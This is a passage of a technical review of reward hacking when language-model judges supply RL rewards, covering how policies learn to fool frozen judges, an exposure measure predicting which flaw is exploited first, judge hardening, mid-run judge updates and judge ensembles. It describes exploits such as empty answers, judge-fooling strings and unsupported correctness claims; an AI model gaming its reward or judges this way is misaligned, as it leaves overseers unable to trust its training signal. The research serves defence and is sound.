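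The false-positive rate rose because the answers themselves had become harder for the judge to reject. The rate could also rise if a policy learned to solve the easier problems, since its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. Wang checked for this using 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong before training, and found that the fooled fraction was close to the figure for all problems.

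### Judge quality and the gap between policy and judge

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less deeply. Over the 12 pairs, the correlation between a judge's initial AUC and its plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), and within each model family the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply. But even the best judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted about half of the wrong answers by steps 101 to 150.

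Across model families, a judge's size alone is a poor predictor of its plateau. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. The last two, from the Llama and OLMo families, had similar AUCs and false-positive rates before training. Wang also screened eight other measurements that might predict how a judge would fare, and chose the best one before testing it on three new judges. It predicted no better than AUC, though three judges are too few to be conclusive.

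One theory holds that the gap in ability between judge and policy sets the pace, so that a judge well ahead of its policy lasts longer. Wang defined the gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it is 1.49. If the gap set the pace, the policy in the pair with the 2.40 gap should have taken at least as long to fool its judge. It reached h = 0.5 around step 26, while the other took until about step 90, so it was 3.5 times as fast. At the lower threshold of 0.3, it was 2.6 times as fast.

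Two other pairs, with gaps of 1.76 and 0.99, gave the same result. The policy in the pair with the larger gap reached h = 0.5 in 19 steps, while the other policy took 37. In both comparisons the weaker judge was hacked faster, which suggests that the judge's quality matters more than its lead over the policy.

The rest of the data cannot confirm this. Over all 12 pairs, the onset correlated at 0.51 with the judge's AUC and at 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero. Wang concludes that the experiment cannot formally separate the two explanations. The experiment also barely tests judges weaker than their policies, the case that matters most as policies improve, because nearly every judge was at least as large as its policy. The one smaller judge solved 58.5% of the problems, close to its policy's 61%, so it wasn't clearly weaker. A later experiment with a frozen Gemini judge tests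 a policy stronger than its judge.

The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning, and the runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so a more careful set-up might last longer. The results could still understate the problem, because the policies were tiny by current standards and the runs were short. The plateau figures are averages over steps 101 to 150, but the fooled fraction for the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge was still rising after that. The program that supplied the gold labels also marked some right answers wrong. Correcting this lowers the plateau for the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 0.41 to 0.37 but barely changes the others.

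### Answers that become more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) offers the explanation that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both wrote and judged answers to GSM8K problems. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy on 1,319 test problems stayed at about 0.20.

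Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, its judging might have become more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by giving the new answers to a frozen copy of the original model. On a subset of the test problems, this copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 44% to 93%. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so training had mainly made them more convincing. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the known answer, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed the same.

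That gap has a simple upper limit. If p is the policy's accuracy, the judge accepts a share p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR of all answers. Subtracting p gives

gap = (1 − p) × FPR − p × FNR ≤ 1 − p

With an accuracy of 0.21, the gap could be at most 0.79, and Zhou measured 0.74. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The gap can therefore be small because the policy gives few wrong answers, even if the judge is poor at catching them, and harder problems would expose that weakness again.

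Other judges also accepted many of the new wrong answers. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 77% of them, up from 57% before training. A judge from the Llama family, which had no part in the training, accepted 57%, up from 48%. If a frozen judge is replaced partway through a run, the policy's answers may therefore already fool the new one.

Zhou found one change that did work. The judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only if the two matched. On wrong answers, its false-positive rate was 0.012. When Zhou merely told it to recompute the solution before scoring, the rate was 0.719. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

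FPR ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on those problems)

which was 0.07 here. In a further experiment, Zhou hid the policy's answer while the judge solved the problem and used the resulting verdict as the reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, although the policy's accuracy did not improve either.

This defence depends on the judge's ability to do the task. On programming problems, answering first improved larger judges but made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The defence also requires an answer that can be matched exactly. The judge in the discount task could write its own interpretation first, but two sound interpretations may differ.

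Zhou's main experiment exaggerates the danger for ordinary use because the policy had to answer without reasoning, which held its accuracy near 20% on problems that the same model could solve 93% of the time. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, hacking appeared in only three of five runs.

### Frozen rewards that held

Some frozen judges have stayed accurate for a whole run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge once, on answers from four other models, so that its score would match the probability of an answer being right, then froze it and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. The run was short, but 100 steps is long enough to be informative, because every pair in Wang's experiment had typically reached h = 0.3 within 50. Calibration can't fully explain the result, because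 Wang calibrated the judges too.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on competition mathematics. Their judge was a value model, which estimates how likely an attempt is to end in a right answer. It had learned from about 560,000 attempts labelled by a checker. They froze it and used it as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy, in three runs of 310 to 378 steps. The judge's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones did not decline significantly.

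The form of the reward made a large difference. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the value model scored longer ones lower. When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the policy's answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps. They then corrected the score for length and turned it into a yes-or-no verdict:

reward = 1 if v − b(length) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here v is the value model's score, b is the average effect of length and τ is a threshold, with b and τ fitted once on 512 answers. An answer that passes gets no extra reward for a higher score, which reduces the incentive to exploit the remaining bias. When the score was corrected for length but kept continuous, accuracy on one competition peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% reached with checker labels, and then fell.

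This qualifies the finding by Zhang and colleagues that finer scores train better policies. Finer scores carry more information, but they also reward small shifts toward the judge's biases. Over a long run, the second effect may matter more. But a yes-or-no verdict does not protect against answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

Li and colleagues' policy also had little room to improve. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on checker labels. A policy that changes so little keeps producing the kind of answer that the value model has already seen. When Li and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so that almost none finished, the value model became unreliable and validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The method also needs a large number of checker labels to start with, and developers don't have these for interpretations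 of sales data.

### Exposure and the first exploited flaw

Wang's policies made ordinary mistakes from the start, so they did not have to discover anything unusual to earn undeserved reward. For rarer flaws, Lyu and colleagues asked which one a policy will find first. A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the two rates and the number of answers per step to get the pattern's exposure:

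exposure = answers per step × rate of production × FPR for that pattern

This is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers of that kind per step, measured before training. Suppose each step has 256 answers, and pattern A appears in 2% of them. If the judge accepts pattern A 60% of the time, it rewards 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 of these answers per step. Pattern B appears in 0.5% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, which gives about 1.2. The judge accepts a larger share of B answers, but the policy should exploit A first because A earns more rewards per step.

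The researchers tested this in 36 runs of 300 steps, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. The patterns were 14 kinds of degenerate answer, such as empty or irrelevant text and unsupported claims of correctness, which the researchers had added to the policy's fine-tuning data at controlled frequencies. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrongly accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

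In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first exploited pattern had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest rate of production in only 2. Before ten further runs, the researchers used exposure to predict which pattern would be exploited first and recorded their predictions, nine of which were correct.

Exposure also roughly predicts the timing. Patterns collected between 234 and 804 rewards before the exploitation threshold, so a pattern with twice the exposure gets there in about half the time. The fitted relation was

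ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure)

By this estimate, pattern A takes over at about step 88. Pattern B would take over at about step 240, though in the 36 runs no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within 300 steps.

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Part of the reason is that, as in the discount example, GRPO gives a wrongly accepted answer a larger advantage, and so reinforces it more strongly, when the judge accepts few others in its group. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, for an advantage of about 0.7.

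To be reinforced, a pattern must also score higher than the average answer in its group. Pattern A is accepted 60% of the time, so its expected advantage is positive on hard problems, where the average is 20%, and slightly negative on easy ones, where the average is 64%. Developers therefore have reason to worry about hard training problems in particular, since honest attempts at those are least likely to score as well as an exploit.

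### Longer runs

Exposure identifies the first exploited pattern, but other patterns can take over later. This happened in six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, and the later pattern always had a higher false-positive rate than the one before it. Once a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time fills most groups, the average acceptance rate approaches 60%, and only answers that the judge accepts more often still earn a positive advantage. In three runs, a pattern with an initial exposure of 1.5 or less had replaced the first one by step 300. Pattern B could overtake A in the same way if the policy still produced B.

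A longer run therefore tends to move the policy towards the worst of the judge's flaws that its samples still exploit. Blocking a flaw once it appears may not gain much time. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the pattern that had originally taken over blocked, and another pattern took over only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Longer runs can also exploit rarer flaws. In 174,760 answers from the original policy, only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted every one, their combined exposure would be 0.028 with 256 answers per step. Consistent with this, control runs without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Extending the fitted relation far beyond its data puts the takeover near step 11,000, slightly after R1-Zero's 10,400-step run ended. This estimate is unreliable, because a rare pattern may die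 out before it earns enough reward. But exposure grows with the number of answers per step, so a run with ten times as many answers per step could reach the same flaw in about a tenth as many steps.

A reference-free judge may be fooled much sooner. Wang's smaller policy got about 76% of its 64 answers per step wrong early in training, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge initially accepted 26.5% of wrong answers, so it gave roughly 13 undeserved rewards per step from the beginning. These rewards were spread over many kinds of mistake, so Lyu and colleagues' timing formula does not strictly apply, but the policy did not need to find a rare trick to earn them.

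Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy, using known patterns and deliberate additions to its training data, and a larger policy may find flaws that nobody listed. Their measure still suggests auditing more than once, because the policy's rate of producing a given pattern changes during training even though a frozen judge's acceptance rate for it stays the same. In six of the runs with recorded predictions, the winning pattern collected rewards at two to three times its initial exposure and took over after roughly two thirds of the predicted number of steps. An audit from before training was already too optimistic by step 60.

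## MiniMax-M1 and other runs that update the judge

A frozen judge keeps the same flaws throughout a run, which gives the policy time to find them. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, instead changed its judge during training when the policy began to exploit it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning for three weeks on 512 GPUs.

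Checkers scored the mathematics, logic and programming problems. For about 25,000 other prompts, the reward came mainly from a generative judge. For questions with a known answer, the judge rated how well the policy's answer agreed with it on a five-level scale. For open-ended requests, such as creative writing, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and returned 1 for better, 0 for similar or −1 for worse. For instructions with testable constraints, the reward combined a checker's test of the constraints with the judge's assessment of quality.

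The judge preferred long answers, even over shorter ones that might have been better. The team first tried to remove this bias before reinforcement learning began. They trained the judge on data with a wider range of lengths and quality, added adversarial examples and refined its architecture. They also measured its accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark. These precautions frequently failed once reinforcement learning started, and the policy's answers grew longer.

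The team therefore tracked answer length throughout the run, watching for answers that grew longer and earned more reward without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. When they saw this pattern, they recalibrated the judge immediately and continued training. They also clipped and normalised the rewards to limit the effect of extreme scores. Training started with tasks scored by a checker, and the team gradually mixed in tasks scored by the judge.

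The report does not state how much extra length triggered a recalibration, how often the judge was recalibrated, or what recalibration involved. It could have meant new labels, new weights or a simple correction for length. The report also describes no comparison run in which the judge was left unchanged. MiniMax's experience is therefore good evidence that correcting a judge in advance can fail in a large run, but weak evidence that recalibration solves the problem. Length is also unusually easy to monitor, because a program can count it. If the policy in the discount task learned to make false claims about robustness, no such count would reveal it.

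Other teams describe their updates in more detail. Some retrain the judge on newly labelled answers from the policy, and some fine-tune it on exploits they have found. Others leave the judge's weights unchanged and rewrite the criteria it applies.

### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

To retrain a judge, developers sample answers from the current policy, get gold labels for them, train the judge on those labels and resume the run. The labels then cover the kind of answer the policy now writes. In the discount task, about 2% of the policy's paragraphs initially claim that the result "holds under alternative specifications", so a sample of 500 contains about 10 of them. By the time 90% of paragraphs make the claim, a sample of the same size contains about 450. The judge can learn much more about the flaw from the later sample, but by then the policy has learned to exploit it. If a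 flaw affects only one paragraph in a thousand, about 61% of samples of 500 will contain no example of it.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this cycle in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the judge is a reward model. Its experiments used AlpacaFarm, a controlled RLHF benchmark. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each cycle as the reward models came closer to the gold preferences, but each cycle improved the policy less than the one before.

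The results also depended on which policy each cycle started from. Returning to the original policy was the robust choice, but it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This is a problem for any long run that repairs the judge and continues from the current policy, because the policy keeps the behaviour it learned from the old judge.

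Recovery may be difficult partly because, under GRPO, the policy learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. Suppose 99% of the policy's answers have become empty strings, and the developers retrain the judge to reject them. In a group of 16, the chance that every answer is empty is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. The repaired judge gives all of these answers zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. It can relearn to write proper answers only from the other 15% of groups. If the developers repair the judge late, the policy may therefore recover slowly even if the repair is accurate.

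Some methods retrain the judge continuously instead of in separate cycles. PRIME continuously retrains a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME's finding that a process reward model trained only in advance becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning proceeds. DeepSeek's team also retrained the proof judge in DeepSeekMath-V2 as the policy improved.

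### Fine-tuning on known exploits

Developers can also harden a judge by fine-tuning it on answers that fool it, labelled as wrong. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short strings that a judge would accept in place of a solution. They combined these with ordinary wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones to make 10,000 training examples, then fine-tuned the judge by training a small set of added weights.

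They tested the result with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that saw the correct answer to each problem. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained for 500 steps on problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They did ten runs with the original judge and ten with the hardened one, and each run produced 8,000 answers. The mean number of false positives per run fell from 655 with the original judge to 42 with the hardened one, or from 8.2% of answers to 0.5%.

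A few very bad runs inflate the first figure. Gupta and Joshi report that the median fell from 168 to 40. Even so, five of the ten runs with the original judge collapsed, which they defined as having at least 200 false positives, and none of the runs with the hardened judge did. On GSM8K, the number of collapsed runs fell from three to zero.

Hardening also nearly eliminated an exploit that the policy had found on its own, which was giving empty answers. These made up 88% of the original judge's false positives. Across both datasets, the number the judge accepted fell from 11,594 to 74. The fine-tuning therefore taught the judge something more general than rejecting a list of specific strings.

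Exploits that are new to a hardened judge can still work. Gupta and Joshi report false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31% for strings from a fresh search, but this range does not describe the judge from the MATH runs. Li, Wu and Liu report rates of 12.25% and 31% for two hardened versions of a different model, Omni-Judge, against 3,954 new strings found on other models. When they searched for new exploits on the hardened 30-billion-parameter judge from the MATH runs, none of 807 attempts succeeded, although the same kind of search supplied both that judge's training examples and its test.

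The two versions of Omni-Judge differed in how the team sampled the known exploits. A few kinds of exploit dominated the training pool for the version at 31%, while the version at 12.25% was trained on all nine kinds equally often. The effect of breadth was even larger in a separate test, which measured the share of test prompts on which at least one of 572 unseen strings fooled Omni-Judge. That share was 4% after fine-tuning on ten strings spread across the kinds, but 99.9% after fine-tuning on fifty strings, most of them from two kinds.

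The team trained only one judge for each setting, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results still suggest that developers should be careful about hardening a judge by training it on the exploits the policy has found so far. A collapsed run may produce thousands of examples, nearly all of the same exploit, as happened with the empty answers.

Choosing a judge that already looks robust is not a reliable alternative. In tests by Li, Wu and Liu, known exploits fooled general-verifier on fewer than 4% of prompts in every dataset. Huang and colleagues' policies had also failed to hack it. But when Li, Wu and Liu used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed. The policy's solutions stopped before giving an answer, and the judge generated the missing answer itself and accepted it.

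### Hardening a judge of open-ended answers

Hardening worked less well in an experiment where the judge had no correct answer to compare against. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. During training, they identified 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once.

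They then used these behaviours to retrain the reward model. For each prompt, they paired a preferred reply that showed none of the behaviours with a rejected reply that showed at least one. The preferred reply also had to score highly under the original reward model. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%.

A policy trained against the new reward model hacked it too. The quality of its replies rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. Most of the behaviours it exploited were not on the original list, so the retraining may have closed the known routes but left others open. Training a policy against the repaired model is a more demanding test than trying the old exploits again. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, reports that repairing a process reward model eliminated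 every exploit detected on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but the policy in the counselling experiment could also use exploits that nobody had detected.

Hardening may have worked better in mathematics because the judge has a narrower task there. It only compares an answer with a known result, and rejecting anything without a matching result rules out many exploits at once. A counselling reply can score well with a reward model in many ways without helping the patient. The interpretation in the discount task is more like the counselling reply than the mathematical answer.

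In both experiments, the judge stayed frozen during the reinforcement learning run, so the results show the effect of switching to a better judge before training, but not of updating the judge during the run.

### Adding penalties during the run

Baldo and colleagues developed a method called Dynalize for updating the reward while the policy trains. It leaves the reward model's weights alone and subtracts points for behaviours on a changing list of penalties:

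reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large language model, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers. It also receives their scores and whether each had a positive or negative advantage, which shows what training is reinforcing. It looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model appears to reward, and can propose one new penalty if it finds evidence in answers to at least two prompts. A second check discards the proposal if an existing penalty covers the behaviour. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the whole list of penalties. The system removes a penalty when none of the answers sampled at a step triggers it.

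For instance, suppose two of four counselling replies begin with "Okay", and the reward model scores these 1.2 and the other two 1.0. The team's version of GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, and training makes "Okay" more common. With a penalty of 0.5, the scores become 0.7 and 1.0 and the advantages become −0.15 and +0.15, so training makes "Okay" less common. If all four replies began with "Okay", each would lose 0.5 and the penalty would cancel out when the mean is subtracted, so the penalty has to be added before the behaviour appears in almost every reply.

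The team trained a policy with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on counselling and, separately, on short stories. They measured the quality of its answers with external benchmarks.

| Task and benchmark | Reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (MindEval) | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
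| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". Under Dynalize, the share of "Okay" replies also began to grow, but it stopped growing once a penalty covered that opening. By the end of training, the average reply under Dynalize showed fewer than two of the listed behaviours, compared with more than four when the reward model was the only reward.

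GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the counselling benchmark, so the policy might have learned to write responses that GLM 5.2 in particular scores highly. Scores from another model, Kimi-K3, make this less likely. At step 200, Kimi-K3 gave the policy with penalties 4.06 and the one without them 3.54, a slightly larger gap than GLM 5.2 found.

The table also cannot separate the benefit of updating the judge's list from the benefit of having a list, because Dynalize both adds a second judge to the reward model and updates that judge's list during the run.

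### Rewriting the whole reward system

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects more clearly. Its method can change the criteria, how the judge scores each one and how the system combines the scores. If the policy starts inventing statistics, for example, a new criterion for factual support may not lower its reward much when the judge gives partial marks. A fixed deduction for each invented figure could work better.

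EvoRS reviews the reward system every five training steps. A designer model reads recent answers with their scores, identifies a weakness and proposes several possible changes. The current system and each proposed version then score the same stored answers. EvoRS adopts the version that best corrects the weakness, as long as it preserves the scores of good answers and the distinctions between answers to the same prompt. If no version is better, EvoRS keeps the current system. The criteria and scoring rules then remain fixed until the next review.

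The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on writing and role-play, with a 27-billion-parameter model as the judge. Three other models scored the final benchmarks, and a separate audit measured how often the answers showed predefined hacking patterns.

| Reward | Writing score | Writing, hacking rate | Role-play score | Role-play, hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
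| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The most informative test used the reward system from the end of EvoRS training, unchanged, for a new run. The writing score was 0.7 points lower than with EvoRS, and the role-play score was 5.1 points lower, slightly below its level before training. The final system worked well at the end of a run in which the reward had changed along with the policy, but it worked poorly for a policy starting from the beginning.

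This is the best evidence here for updating a judge during training, particularly on role-play, where the differences are large, but it does not show that a fixed judge must fail. EvoRS may have dropped criteria that mattered early in the run, so a fixed system with every useful criterion might have done better than the final version alone. When only the criteria changed, and the scoring methods and their combination stayed fixed, EvoRS scored 0.4 points lower on writing and 4.5 lower on role-play, so most of the role-play gain depended on more than new criteria.

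EvoRS also did better than fixed rubrics when the judge and the policy had 8 billion parameters each. It raised the role-play score from 64.5 to 65.7, while fixed rubrics lowered it to 62.8. However, the judge was a specialised reward model, so it may have been better at judging than the policy despite being the same size. The designer also had a separate role, and a policy that could mislead both the judge and the designer would be a harder test.

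### Where the new labels come from

Every update needs information about what the judge got wrong. Experts can provide it, but their time is expensive and a long run may need new labels many times. A checker can label thousands of answers cheaply, but only for the part of the task it tests. In the discount task, it could help retrain the judge to recognise wrong numbers but not unsound interpretations.

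Dynalize and EvoRS avoid the need for new human labels by having another model identify the problems, so the quality of the update depends on that model. After reading a small sample, GLM 5.2 can identify a repeated opening or a habit of asking several questions at once. A flawed argument is harder to catch when it takes a different form each time. Wang's policies, for example, earned undeserved reward through ordinary mistakes in school mathematics, which shared no single phrase or format that a penalty could target. Rewriting the criteria will not remove a mistake that the model proposing the updates cannot recognise.

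Choosing carefully which answers to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained on its own judgments of which answers were right. Supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. For a judge that needs retraining, the useful labels are probably those for answers that are both common in the current run and hard for the judge to assess.

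### Changing rewards and returning exploits

Updating a judge during a run may change the score it gives the same answer, which is one reason some developers freeze the judge. GRPO reduces this problem because its advantages stay the same when an update lowers every score in a group by the same amount. An algorithm that predicts future rewards from earlier ones would have to relearn its predictions after such an update.

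The change still makes the reward curve harder to read. If the judge accepts 60% of answers before recalibration and 45% afterwards, the stricter judge alone could account for the drop. Developers can check by scoring one stored set of answers with both versions of the judge. EvoRS makes a similar comparison before it adopts an update. When Li, Chen and colleagues removed its ability to reject changes that brought no improvement, the role-play score fell by 1.8 points and the writing score by 0.2, which suggests that some of the proposed updates were harmful.

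Updates can also bring back old exploits. Dynalize removes a penalty when the sampled answers no longer trigger it, which keeps the list short but leaves the reward model's underlying preference in place. If the behaviour returns, GLM 5.2 has to find it again. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent's software without training its weights. This system makes criteria dormant when the failures they describe disappear, and can reactivate them if those failures recur. A developer who retrains a judge can get similar protection by keeping old exploits in the training data.

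This protection matters because a policy may keep an exploit even after the reward stops favouring it. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, as Gupta and Joshi report, a perfect checker periodically replaced the flawed one. Using it every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger. The flawed checker returned between corrections, so these intervals can't be used directly as a retraining schedule. But they show that occasional correction may be too little when the judge rewards the exploit at all the steps in between.

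### When the judge changes with the policy

The judge can also get worse along with the policy. This risk is clearest when the policy supplies its own reward. In majority-vote training, the policy answers a question several times and the most common answer is treated as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which the accuracy of these rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Each update made the most common answers more common, including the wrong ones, so the policy was increasingly rewarded for its own mistakes.

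Freezing the source of reward does not reliably prevent this kind of failure. Self-certainty rewards a policy for answers in which a model's predictions are confident. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy exploited a frozen scorer at around step 100, while an online scorer that changed with the policy was not exploited in 150 steps. Training on self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere, so 150 steps is too few to show that the online scorer would have remained reliable.

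A third comparison found almost no difference between a frozen critic and one that changed with the policy. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on simulated consumer-service tasks with rules about how to act. The same model served as a self-critic and penalised actions it classified as rule violations. Both the frozen and the changing critic caught every real violation, but task success was zero with either one. The policy committed 0.94 violations per episode with the changing critic and 0.93 with the frozen one.

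Li and Shi attribute both failures to what they call a false-positive rate of about 6%. Here, a false positive means that the critic reported a violation where there was none, which is different from a judge accepting a wrong answer. The 6% is also the share of the critic's reports that were wrong, not the share of acceptable episodes that it penalised. Those two figures can be very different. If the critic catches every violation and a share v of episodes contain one, then

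share of reports that are right = v / (v + (1 − v) × F)

where F is the share of acceptable episodes that the critic wrongly penalises. With 94% of its reports right, F is about 6% when half of all episodes contain a violation. When 94% of episodes contain one, F is 100%, and the critic is penalising every episode.

The reported figures are close to the second case but are not enough to confirm it, because one episode may contain several violations and the critic's accuracy may come from a different sample. If the second case is what happened, the critic was a much worse judge than a 6% error rate suggests.

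A program that checked the same rules did better, with 0.38 violations per episode and an average success rate of 0.33. This result is uncertain, because the standard deviation of the success rate across its three runs was 0.47, which is what one completely successful run and two complete failures would produce. The frozen critic also failed, so a changing critic was not necessary for failure. The experiment does not establish that a 6% error rate was the cause, because the researchers did not vary that rate while keeping everything else the same. A critic that penalised every episode equally would give GRPO nothing to compare. Freezing such a critic would not help, and letting it change with the policy would help only if it learned to recognise acceptable conduct.

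## Ensembles of judges under long optimisation

Updating a judge helps only if a person or another model identifies its mistakes. In an ensemble, several judges score every answer, and the reward combines their scores. If the judges make different mistakes, an answer that one wrongly scores highly should get a lower score from another, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of the unsound interpretations in the discount task, and their mistakes are independent. All three will accept the same unsound interpretation only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if each judge also rejects 10% of sound interpretations, requiring all three to accept will reject 27% of them (1 − 0.9³), so J rises only from 0.70 for one judge to 0.72. A majority vote accepts 10.4% of the unsound interpretations but rejects only 2.8% of the sound ones, which gives a J of 0.87. If errors were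 purely random, the majority vote would be the better reward. Unanimity makes more sense when the main worry is false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

### Ways to combine scores

Scores from several judges can be combined in more ways than verdicts can. The table applies five rules for combining them to three answers, which each judge scores from 0 to 1. The first answer is wrong and fools two of the three judges, the second is sound but unremarkable, and the third is wrong and fools all three.

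| Rule | Wrong, fools two (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Sound (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Wrong, fools all (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Unanimity (1 if all exceed 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mean and the median rank the first answer above the sound one. The minimum, the penalty for disagreement and unanimity all correct this. But no rule ranks the third answer below the sound one, because its scores look the same as those of a very good answer.

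The rules also assume that the judges' scores share a scale. Training reward models on comparisons doesn't guarantee this, since adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. If one model scores all answers to a prompt five points lower than the others do, its score is always the minimum and the other models have no influence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this by penalising a reward model during training when its scores for a pair of answers did not sum to roughly zero. The mean needs no such correction under GRPO, because these constants cancel out.

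### Effective votes

When judges tend to make the same mistakes, each new one adds less information. Suppose every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of n judges is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single judge, whereas for independent judges it would be 1/n. The ensemble therefore carries as much information as this number of independent judges:

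effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges can be worth only about two independent votes when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the mean correlation between errors (ρ) for nine language models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The mean correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 votes. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, it was 0.44, which gives 1.99 votes.

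As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.391 no number of similar judges could provide the equivalent of more than 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and these unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Using judges from different companies helped little in Kohli's panel, where the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found a clearer difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, but the 21 configurations were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's test, asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

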